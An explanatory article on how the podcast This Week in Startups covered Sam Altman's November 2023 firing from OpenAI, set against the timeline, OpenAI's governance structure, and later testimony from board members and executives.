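# This Week in Startups on Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI, November 2023

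## The two episodes and the five days they covered

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By late Tuesday 21 November, Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. This Week in Startups, a podcast about founders and investors that has run since 2009, covered the crisis in two hour-long episodes before anyone knew how it would end. Jason Calacanis, an entrepreneur turned investor, hosted both.

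Calacanis streamed the first episode, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI, chaos ensues!* (2023), live on YouTube and X on the evening of the dismissal. His guest was Sunny Madra, who ran a small AI company and reviewed new AI products on the show every Monday. They took questions from the audience, which numbered about 7,700 across both platforms at one point. The venture capitalist David Sacks joined them about eighteen minutes into the second episode, *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023).

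The date of the second episode is a little less certain. One of the show's pages gives 20 November, and a newer one gives the 21st. The 21st is probably the release date, since the podcast feed also lists the first episode a day late, on the 18th. The contents also fit Monday the 20th. The summary mentions employees' threats to resign en masse, which began that morning, and the last chapter is a round of predictions about whether Altman would return.

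### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal because of the way OpenAI had grown. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) benefits all of humanity. By 2019, as Fortune (2023) recounted, its leaders had realised that the research would probably be very expensive, and they set up a commercial arm under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in this capped-profit company, but OpenAI negotiated a ceiling on returns with each of them in advance. Any returns above the ceiling went to the nonprofit.

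The legal chain had more links than that. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* sets it out from the top down:

1. A board of directors ran the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc.
2. The nonprofit owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, and through it controlled the whole commercial side.
3. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and the outside investors.
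4. The holding company owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft had a minority interest in it.

Microsoft's interest was limited to a claim on profits. It had reportedly invested $13 billion, according to Axios' *What we know on Sam Altman's shock exit* (2023), but had no board seat or other legal means of influence. (In the first episode, the speakers used the figures of $10 billion and 49%, and also noted the missing seat.) The other investors had no say either. They had signed a partnership agreement that, as *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains, put the partnership under the nonprofit's board and bound it to the nonprofit's charitable purposes. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only those without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. This arrangement lasted until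 28 October 2025, when OpenAI announced in *Our structure* that the commercial arm had become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation.

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members, so a majority required four votes. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists the members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had left in March, and according to Platformer the board had arguably shifted away from corporate interests by the time it fired Altman.

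### From the dismissal to the return

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman to arrange a video call for the next day, according to the timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), and OpenAI reportedly lined up Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to succeed him. A later account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, places the board's vote on the same Thursday.

At noon on Friday, California time, Altman joined a call with every director except Brockman, and they told him he was fired. According to Brockman's timings, reproduced in Synthedia's *Timeline of the 106-Hour OpenAI Saga, Altman Will Return, New Board Formed* (2023), Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19 and sent him a meeting link at 12:23. On the call that followed, Brockman learned that he was off the board but could keep his job.

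OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal at about 12:30. Its statement (OpenAI, 2023) named Murati interim chief executive and gave one reason for the firing, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft had learned of it a minute before the public did. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) was on Fortune's website by 12:40. Brockman quit a few hours later. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* put his resignation in the late afternoon and other outlets put it in the evening, probably because they used different time zones. Three senior researchers reportedly resigned as well.

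On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Investors were by now pressing the directors to take Altman back, and a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion was in doubt. Fortune (2023) relayed a report in The Verge that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, then wavered and let a 5 p.m. deadline pass.

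Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate and set another 5 p.m. deadline, according to Tech Brew's *A timeline of OpenAI’s roller-coaster weekend* (2023). The talks failed. Murati had told staff that she and her team were the first to ask for Altman's reinstatement. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, after three other candidates had turned the job down. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to report on the whole affair within 30 days.

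About two hours after the talks broke down, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Accounts differ on the date because he posted the announcement just before 3 a.m. Eastern time on Monday (Michigan Public, 2023), when it was still Sunday in California. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) is dated 19 November.

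On Monday 20 November, OpenAI staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. An early count had 505 signatures from about 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, although he had told staff the night before that he and the other three directors stood by their decision. Fortune (2023) reported that he publicly regretted his part in it and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still refused to give in.

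They held out for one more day, until OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that it had an agreement in principle for Altman's return, in a statement quoted in PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). It was about 10 p.m. in California, 106 hours after the noon call. Many accounts date the announcement to Wednesday 22 November because it was already Wednesday in New York. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. The return became formal on 29 November, when Altman and Taylor wrote to the staff. Murati went back to her old post, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

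### What the speakers could know

When Calacanis and Madra went on air on Friday, they had the board's statement and Altman's short farewell on X. Within the first few minutes they added that Brockman had quit "moments ago". They also had the report that Microsoft had learned of the dismissal one minute before the announcement. Near the end of the hour they read out a post by the technology journalist Kara Swisher, whose sources described a clash over the company's profit motive and the speed of its work. Her post shifted their guesses about the cause from Altman's private deal-making towards the nonprofit structure.

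They did not know how each director had voted. One of them reasoned that Altman could not have voted on his own dismissal and that Brockman and Sutskever would surely have backed him, so all three independent directors must have voted against him. They had, but so had Sutskever. One clue was that OpenAI's statement listed Sutskever, but not Brockman, among the remaining directors. Hardly anyone outside the company could have known how far Sutskever had gone. Newsday reported that in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

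By the second recording, more was public. Lightcap's memo had leaked, and Bloomberg had described Sutskever as the leader of the move against Altman. Shear was nominally in charge, and most of the staff had threatened to leave. The three speakers still had no explanation from the board beyond its one sentence about candour. They also had good reason to think Altman would not return, because the talks had collapsed the night before and Microsoft had announced his new job, but the agreement that brought him back came about a day later.

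### The speakers and their interests

All three had ties to the people or companies they were discussing. Calacanis opened the first episode with a "minor disclaimer" that he knew Altman socially, though they were "not besties or anything", and that they had hundreds of contacts in common. Both had been scouts for Sequoia Capital, looking for young companies on the venture firm's behalf, and Sequoia had backed companies that each of them founded. The firm had also invested in OpenAI and, according to press reports, was one of the investors that pushed for Altman's return that weekend.

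Besides knowing Altman, Calacanis was close to Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI at the start, had left its board and by 2023 had a competing company, xAI. Musk would later sue OpenAI. TechCentral's *Musk says Twitter transition nearly done* (2022) reported that Calacanis and Sacks were among Musk's trusted advisers after he bought Twitter in late 2022. A year later, during the first episode, Calacanis was annoyed by the way X sorted listeners who wanted to speak and said he would take it up with Musk.

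Madra's interest was commercial. His company, Definitive Intelligence, sold software that let people query data in ordinary language. It was founded in 2022 and had raised $25.5 million, according to Data Center Dynamics, before the chip maker Groq (2024) bought it the following March. It was very likely also an OpenAI customer. When the speakers discussed a rumour that OpenAI was asking customers to pay in advance, one who must be Madra doubted it, then said his co-founder had just texted him that their company had received the email.

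Sacks was a venture capitalist who co-hosted another podcast, *All-In*, with Calacanis. Venture capitalists have a professional stake in the usual startup arrangement, which gives investors a say in who runs the company. In one chapter of the second episode, that arrangement is recommended as "battle-tested" and founders are advised not to innovate on corporate structure.

Alex Wilhelm, the show's current co-host, took no part in either episode. He was a journalist at TechCrunch in November 2023, and Calacanis introduced him as co-host on 21 May 2024, in This Week in Startups' *OpenAI drama, billion-dollar exits, and founder salaries with new co-host Alex Wilhelm* (2024).

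### The transcripts

The podcast app Metacast has a full transcript of the first This Week in Startups episode. The transcript is machine-generated and seems uncorrected, with Google's founders, Larry and Sergey, appearing at one point as "Larian Sergei". It has no speaker labels, and its paragraphs often mix remarks by Calacanis and Madra. A reader can tell them apart when one addresses the other by name or mentions his own company, and sometimes from context, but many remarks could belong to either.

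There is much less written material for the second episode. Metacast's This Week in Startups listing has a description and a list of chapters but no transcript, and the show's own page adds a three-point summary. These show what the three men discussed and in what order, but mostly not who argued what. The one exception is that, according to a chapter title, Sacks explained why the situation had no precedent in Silicon Valley.

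## Why the hosts thought Altman was fired, and what witnesses later said

In the first episode, Calacanis and Madra started from the board's phrase "not consistently candid", taking "consistently" to mean more than one incident. Madra then listed the parts of OpenAI's business that might have caused trouble with a board: the shift from a nonprofit to a company with investors, funding that came partly as cloud-computing credits, the complicated Microsoft deal, two security leaks, and the data used to train its models. Calacanis reduced the list to training data, security and the ownership of shares, and added another possible cause, Altman's deals outside the company.

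Rumours about Altman's private conduct were also going around that evening. Calacanis said at the start that the show would not speculate about them, and he kept to that when a listener raised them.

### The four candidate causes

Training data got little attention in the episode, and it does not figure in the main accounts that have come out since.

Calacanis wondered whether Altman had hidden or played down a security breach. Madra knew of two incidents. Some users' information had leaked around March 2023, and after OpenAI launched GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) that November, people found they could read private material that others had put into them. The next day, Lightcap ruled out security as the cause in a memo to staff. A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the firing. According to the summary that OpenAI published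 in March 2024, the firm conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security" or about the company's finances. The finding on finances counts against another theory from the episode, that OpenAI was running short of cash, which Calacanis and Madra had themselves doubted.

Calacanis's favourite theory was that Altman was fired over his deal-making. He cited a Silicon Valley saying, "no conflict, no interest", meaning that anyone well connected enough to be useful will have conflicts of interest. He said he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI had given preferential access to its software to many startups, including many from Y Combinator, the startup programme that Altman used to run. He thought anyone who had invested in those startups and got them early access had a conflict, which was legal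 but probably unfair to everyone else. He also listed Altman's known or rumoured projects: Humane, which made a wearable AI device; the cryptocurrency Worldcoin; a reactor company; and a possible hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive that might compete with Humane. Madra, more charitably, thought Altman might simply have fallen behind on disclosing his conflicts because some 5,000 AI companies wanted something from OpenAI.

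A related theory concerned shares in OpenAI. Altman had told Congress that he owned none, and Calacanis speculated that a foundation or fund Altman controlled might own some. Madra doubted it because OpenAI had so few shareholders that its lawyers could have checked each one and warned Altman before he said anything inaccurate.

This was the closest of Calacanis's guesses, though he had the details wrong. One of Toner's complaints in a May 2024 interview on the podcast The TED AI Show was that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. She said he had constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts the fund's size at $175 million. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was always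 meant to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it.

There was a fund, and the directors had not known who owned it. But Toner objected to what Altman had told them, and her objection did not depend on his making money from the fund. Her examples did not include Humane, Worldcoin or the Ive project, although she said she could not share them all. However, the board strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy after the WilmerHale review, so it evidently thought the policy needed improvement.

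### How the odds moved

Calacanis gave his first odds after about forty minutes. Madra also thought conflicts of interest were the most likely reason at that point but gave no numbers. Both gave odds at the end of the hour.

| Speaker and moment | Conflicts of interest and deals | Corporate structure | Security breach | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calacanis, first figure | 80% | – | – | – |
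| Calacanis, moments later | 70% | – | 20% | 10% |
| Calacanis, end of episode | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Madra, end of episode | 5% | 90% | – | 5% |

Calacanis briefly had structure and conflicts at 40% each before settling on his final numbers. By "structure" they meant the combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit company, which they called the "Franken structure". Madra based his 90% estimate on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is usually the right one.

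### Safety, profit and speed

Calacanis and Madra dismissed the idea that the firing was about safety well before the final odds. They read out an anonymous Reddit post by someone who claimed to be from OpenAI. According to the post, engineers had warned that the company was rushing products out without adequate safety reviews, and Altman had gone ahead anyway. The poster also accused him of chasing profit, citing the planned store for GPTs. The two men agreed that the post was "cap", slang for a lie. They suspected that jealousy explained some of it, and one of them thought the part about Brockman made little sense.

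The hosts reasonably distrusted an anonymous post, but they were just as quick to drop a related idea. When a listener asked whether OpenAI might have secretly reached AGI, one host considered whether there were "things that are happening in the safety zone" that nobody had told the board about, and said it would make a great movie.

Kara Swisher's post about profit and speed came near the end of the hour and also named OpenAI's recent developer day as a point of friction. Calacanis and Madra noticed that this matched the Reddit post, but they still did not add safety to their list of causes. They took the report as evidence about corporate structure. They suggested that the nonprofit's directors might have looked at the business and decided it was not "very non-profit-y", or that lawyers might have warned the directors that they could be personally liable, for instance over unpaid taxes.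 One of the hosts said this had been their position from the beginning. That was only partly accurate, since ownership and structure had been on the original list but Calacanis had considered Altman's deals the most likely cause.

Later evidence mostly contradicts the idea that Altman was fired in a straightforward fight over speed. According to Platformer, Shear said on the Sunday night that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The WilmerHale findings rule out both product safety and the pace of development as reasons for the firing. These denials warrant some caution. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and Taylor and Summers, who led the committee, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. But Shear had no obvious reason to protect Altman, whose job he had just taken.

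Safety reviews do come up repeatedly in the later accounts, though. The most specific examples come from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, whose 2025 book on Altman draws on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models before release. In Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found out that it had approved only one.

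Hagey's second example is a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India before the model's release and without the committee's approval. Windows Central reported that an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended that meeting and had not mentioned it.

Toner made the same complaint more generally in 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. Her account is compatible with WilmerHale's findings, because the directors could object that they were getting inaccurate reports about safety checks without thinking that any product was dangerous or that OpenAI was moving too fast.

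ChatGPT's release is a weaker example. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said, according to Fortune (2024). Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Hardly anyone at the company expected it to be a hit, so it may not have seemed worth bringing to the board.

The Reddit post was therefore closer to the truth than Calacanis and Madra allowed, at least about safety reviews. They were right to doubt its main claim that the board fired Altman for moving too fast, but they became more receptive to much the same claim once Swisher reported it.

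### Dishonesty as the complaint itself

Calacanis and Madra treated the board's phrase mostly as a clue to some other offence, partly because the firing was so sudden. Neither included dishonesty itself in his odds. Madra compared the firing with Uber, which had spent close to a year on its leadership problems and brought in outside firms. He thought a board that acted this suddenly must have found something "black and white", perhaps even criminal. The reply was that it could not be criminal, because the board had described a communication problem, which put it "somewhere between like an ethics or an honesty problem". The directors later said something very close to this. On the show, however, the speaker immediately added that the board might have chosen neutral words to avoid being sued, and the discussion went back to what Altman could have been hiding.

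Calacanis came closest early on, when he suggested that the directors might have become frustrated the "second, third or fourth time this happened". Toner similarly said that Altman could always find an innocent-sounding explanation for any one case, but that after years of this the four directors who fired him had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Her account also fits the rest of the board's sentence in OpenAI's announcement, which said that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". WilmerHale concluded that the statement accurately gave the board's reasons.

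The complaints about Altman were also older than the sudden firing suggested. According to Gizmodo, Toner said that two executives came to the board in October 2023 with screenshots and said they could not trust Altman. They were probably Murati and Sutskever. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, Republic World reported.

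Sutskever had set out his case in a 52-page memo for the three independent directors. Lawyers in Musk's suit questioned him about it under oath on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of the session. The memo's first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. One section said that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, thought about taking GPT-4 Turbo through the Deployment Safety Board. In another episode, Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run. The memo also had a section on "subtle retaliation" against Murati for feedback she had given. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired.

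Much of this was secondhand. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked her story with Kwon. He also had not spoken to Lightcap about an allegation that Murati had passed on from him. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, Sutskever answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, but that he now understood how important firsthand knowledge was.

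Murati's testimony fills part of that gap. In a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's. She had the model reviewed as a precaution. This seems to be the episode in Sutskever's memo, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence.

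Murati also agreed that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "Not always" when asked whether she had found him candid, truthful and honest by the autumn of 2023. She described her criticism as "completely management related". This explanation is also missing from the podcast, where nobody considered that Altman's own executives might have gone to the board about how he managed them.

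All of these witnesses had their own reasons to see things as they did. Murati runs a rival AI company, but she criticised the board for firing Altman. Sutskever has his own company too, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he had nothing obvious to gain from damaging it.

Toner said that after she published a paper in October 2023, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point he had supported her removal. His account helps explain why Altman might have wanted her gone, but it doesn't settle whether Altman lied.

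### Altman's answer and the verdict

WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor and Summers, replying to Toner, said they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. When The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the directors.

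Altman testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 and called himself an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). DW reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted him with a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" and with seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy. Altman told the jury that he had been in a "fog of war" during the weekend of the firing and had gone back to "clean up a mess I didn't make". He also recalled confusion and anger, according to The Ringer (2026). By saying he didn't make the mess, Altman blamed the board for the chaos, but that does not address Toner's examples.

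Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman ended without a finding on whether Altman had lied to his board. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by adding a for-profit arm. Altman replied that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The firing came in mainly as evidence about Altman's character. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quoted Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers as saying during the trial that the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". But on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued after the legal time limit had run out, and the judge dismissed the case, PBS reported.

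## The board's conduct and OpenAI's structure

Calacanis thought the board had botched the announcement, whatever Altman had done. Companies like to release bad news on a Friday so that fewer people notice. In the first This Week in Startups episode on the firing, he called that "one of the stupidest things you could do", because journalists resent working on a Friday night and everyone else has the weekend to talk about the story. The speed bothered Madra more. He had Uber's drawn-out process in mind, and thought boards usually went through something similar before publicly firing a chief executive.

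According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, the directors felt pressure to act as soon as they had a majority, before Altman found out. They reportedly voted on Thursday and fired him the next day, so they probably did not choose Friday with the press in mind.

### Counting the votes

The hosts excluded Altman from their count of the six directors, so three votes made a majority of the remaining five. They assumed Brockman and Sutskever were loyal, so those three had to be D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. This was a little puzzling, because one host would have expected D'Angelo to be "very loyal to Sam".

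They were wrong about Sutskever, who joined the three independent directors to form a majority of four on the six-member board. They also seem to have misjudged D'Angelo. In *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever said it was most likely D'Angelo who had asked him to write his memo about Altman.

The bylaws explain why the fourth vote mattered. OpenAI adopted them in January 2016 and filed them with California in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). It may have amended them since, but The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* still relied on them in November 2023. Under these rules the directors were also the nonprofit's only members, and different rules applied to each role:

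- As members, a majority could remove any director in writing, without a meeting, advance notice or a stated reason.
- As a board, they could dismiss the chief executive by a majority of those present at a meeting, but every director had to have notice, at least 48 hours if it came by phone or email. They could do without a meeting only if every director consented in writing.

To get around the notice requirement, four directors could first sign a document removing Altman and Brockman from the board. They would then be the whole board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. This sequence is an inference from the rules, but it would explain how the directors could decide on Thursday without either man knowing until Friday.

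Three directors could not have done the same, because three of six is only half. They would have had to call a meeting and give Altman two days' notice. If all six directors came, they would have needed a fourth vote. The three-to-two majority the hosts described would have worked only if a director stayed away.

Fortune pointed out that it was odd for Brockman not to know about the meeting, because the chair of a board usually decides when and where it meets. But the bylaws let any two directors call a special meeting, so the others could call one without him.

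### Why the directors told almost no one

Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns about Altman, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever talked to the three independent directors, who asked him for screenshots to support his claims. He sent them the memo on Altman and a similar one criticising Brockman. He used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he did not send the memo on Altman to the full board. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

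The fear was reasonable. Platformer reported that the directors expected Altman to use enormous resources against them, and he did. But secrecy also made it hard to check the evidence. If Sutskever had asked Kwon or Lightcap about Murati's claims, Altman might have found out. An investigation like Uber's would have made that more likely, since outside lawyers would have had to interview the people who worked for him. WilmerHale carried out OpenAI's outside investigation for the new board only after the firing.

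The board's secrecy does not excuse its failure to plan for Friday afternoon. According to Platformer, the directors had not prepared for the staff's disbelief or worked out how to justify such a brief explanation. Sutskever, who had voted with them, later said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and he did not think Toner came to every board meeting in person. Directors who were rarely in the building had few other ways to check what the executives told them, and little standing with the staff when they needed it.

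Calacanis explained the sudden decision differently. He imagined the company's original lawyers telling the independent directors that Altman had ignored their advice, and a second set warning that they could all "get pinched" for what the company had done. He said frightened people flip. The testimony about the firing does not support this. The warnings came from Sutskever and Murati and were about Altman's honesty and management. The only lawyer in Toner's account worked for OpenAI and, she said, tried to pressure her with what she called an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

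### The missing explanation

"In 72 hours, I guarantee you will have all the details of this," Calacanis said on Friday evening. Madra thought they might come out sooner.

When the 72 hours ran out on Monday evening, the public knew a good deal about how the board had fired Altman, including Sutskever's part in it, but very little about why. The This Week in Startups site lists the "abrupt and opaque dismissal" among the key points of the second episode, recorded that day. Toner did not give her detailed public account until the end of May 2024, when *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported it. Sutskever was deposed in October 2025, and jurors heard from Toner, McCauley and Murati in May 2026. The 72-hour forecast was off by six months at best and about two and a half years at worst.

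Rumours spread about the firing. Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Other reports linked the discovery to Q*, an OpenAI model that could solve basic maths problems. Musk shared a letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, accusing Altman and Brockman of deceit. Platformer's sources said the board had never received either letter.

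The directors would not explain Altman's firing even to OpenAI's executives. In Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to either explain why they had fired him or resign, and threatened that the executive team would quit if they did neither.

Fear of lawsuits may partly explain why the board didn't publish its examples, as the hosts guessed, but the nature of its case was probably a bigger obstacle. Toner testified that the directors used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" among themselves and had "no one single cause" in mind. The pattern included resistance to the board's oversight as well as a lack of candour. Any one example would have looked too small to justify firing the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars. Many of the examples had also come from Murati, whom the board had just made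 interim chief executive, and publishing them would have pointed to her as the source.

These are reasons for caution, but they don't make silence a good strategy. Platformer concluded that the silence had doomed the directors, which seems right, because they were asking some 770 people to accept the loss of a popular leader with only one sentence of explanation.

### The "Frankenstein" structure

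Calacanis blamed much of the trouble on OpenAI's "weird Frankenstein corporate structure". He compared it to Firefox, the web browser, which belonged to a nonprofit but brought in hundreds of millions of dollars through a search deal with Google. He guessed that this arrangement had cost tens of millions in legal bills over a decade. Even if he was right, the comparison shows only that such a structure is expensive, and OpenAI could afford the legal bills.

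He also compared OpenAI with two notorious frauds, while saying that it was not one. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had no board, he said, and the blood-testing company Theranos had a board of elderly former generals who knew nothing about blood. These are poor comparisons, because nobody at FTX or Theranos would stand up to the founder, whereas OpenAI's directors fired theirs. Theranos was also an ordinary investor-owned company, as was Apple, whose firing of Steve Jobs comes up in the second episode's key points, so both are weak evidence for conventional structures. The Theranos comparison works better as a complaint about directors' experience. Madra had noticed that OpenAI's board lacked the usual venture investors and public-company directors, and Sutskever's remark about inexperience supports his point.

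The second episode has a chapter on Altman's pay, which the show's listing describes as his "misaligned incentives packages (or lack thereof)". The usual argument for giving a chief executive shares is that they get rich only if the company does well. Altman had none, so he would make his money from his other ventures, where Calacanis had suspected conflicts of interest from the start. He also had no shares to lose by leaving. In the first episode, Calacanis wondered how someone without equity could have an employment agreement.

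This argument has some merit, but a large shareholding would have given Altman a personal reason to put profit first, which OpenAI's limits on directors' financial stakes were meant to guard against. It is also unclear whether shares would have made him more candid with the board, and the directors' main complaint was that he was not candid.

The following chapter recommends Silicon Valley's standard structure, in which major investors have board seats. An experienced investor would probably have asked the directors what they planned to tell the staff on Friday afternoon. Such an investor would also have had a strong financial reason to keep Altman.

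### What the structure was for

OpenAI had designed its structure to keep investors from having final authority. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, described it as a way to limit any one company's control over the technology. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of its investment vehicles, opens with a warning to investors that the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that there may never be a profit.

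Altman had used the board's power over him as a selling point, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) pairs this quote with one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who said after Altman's return, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

The hosts' criticism is therefore partly mistaken, because they treated the investors' lack of a say as a defect when the structure was designed to deny them one. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) saw no apparent conflict of interest in the directors' decision, unless they had mainly wanted to entrench themselves as a bloc of effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. That exception could apply to Toner, since by her own account Altman had been trying to get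 her off the board. But entrenchment does not explain why Sutskever, who had at one point supported her removal, voted with her.

Toner took the mission very literally. Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Her answer is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, because the mission was to benefit humanity and the company was only a means to it, but it was a disastrous thing to tell executives who were deciding whether to resign.

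The board kept its legal power throughout, and no court or shareholder overturned its vote. The directors gave in because the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them, but they won concessions. Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign, according to Platformer. In the end, D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back, and the new board agreed to an investigation.

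McCauley testified at the trial that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra. By May 2024 she and Toner had changed their minds, arguing in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments needed to regulate AI companies. Their own mistakes make OpenAI an imperfect test of their argument. With firsthand evidence and a prepared explanation, the board might have kept more of the staff on its side. But it would still have been asking them to put the mission ahead of a great deal of money, and the bylaws gave it no way to make them stay.

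### The 2025 conversion

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but kept the nonprofit in control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the terms. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

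The campaign Not For Private Gain had objected to an earlier version of the restructuring plan. It warned that the company's directors would no longer have a primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the certificate of incorporation, and that the nonprofit would have too little power over them. The final terms meet the first objection only on safety and security. There is also little separation between the two boards. The safety committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other nonprofit director must stay off it, but the rest can serve on both.

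Musk's lawsuit sought to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the lawsuit failed and that OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, remained on course for a stock market listing.

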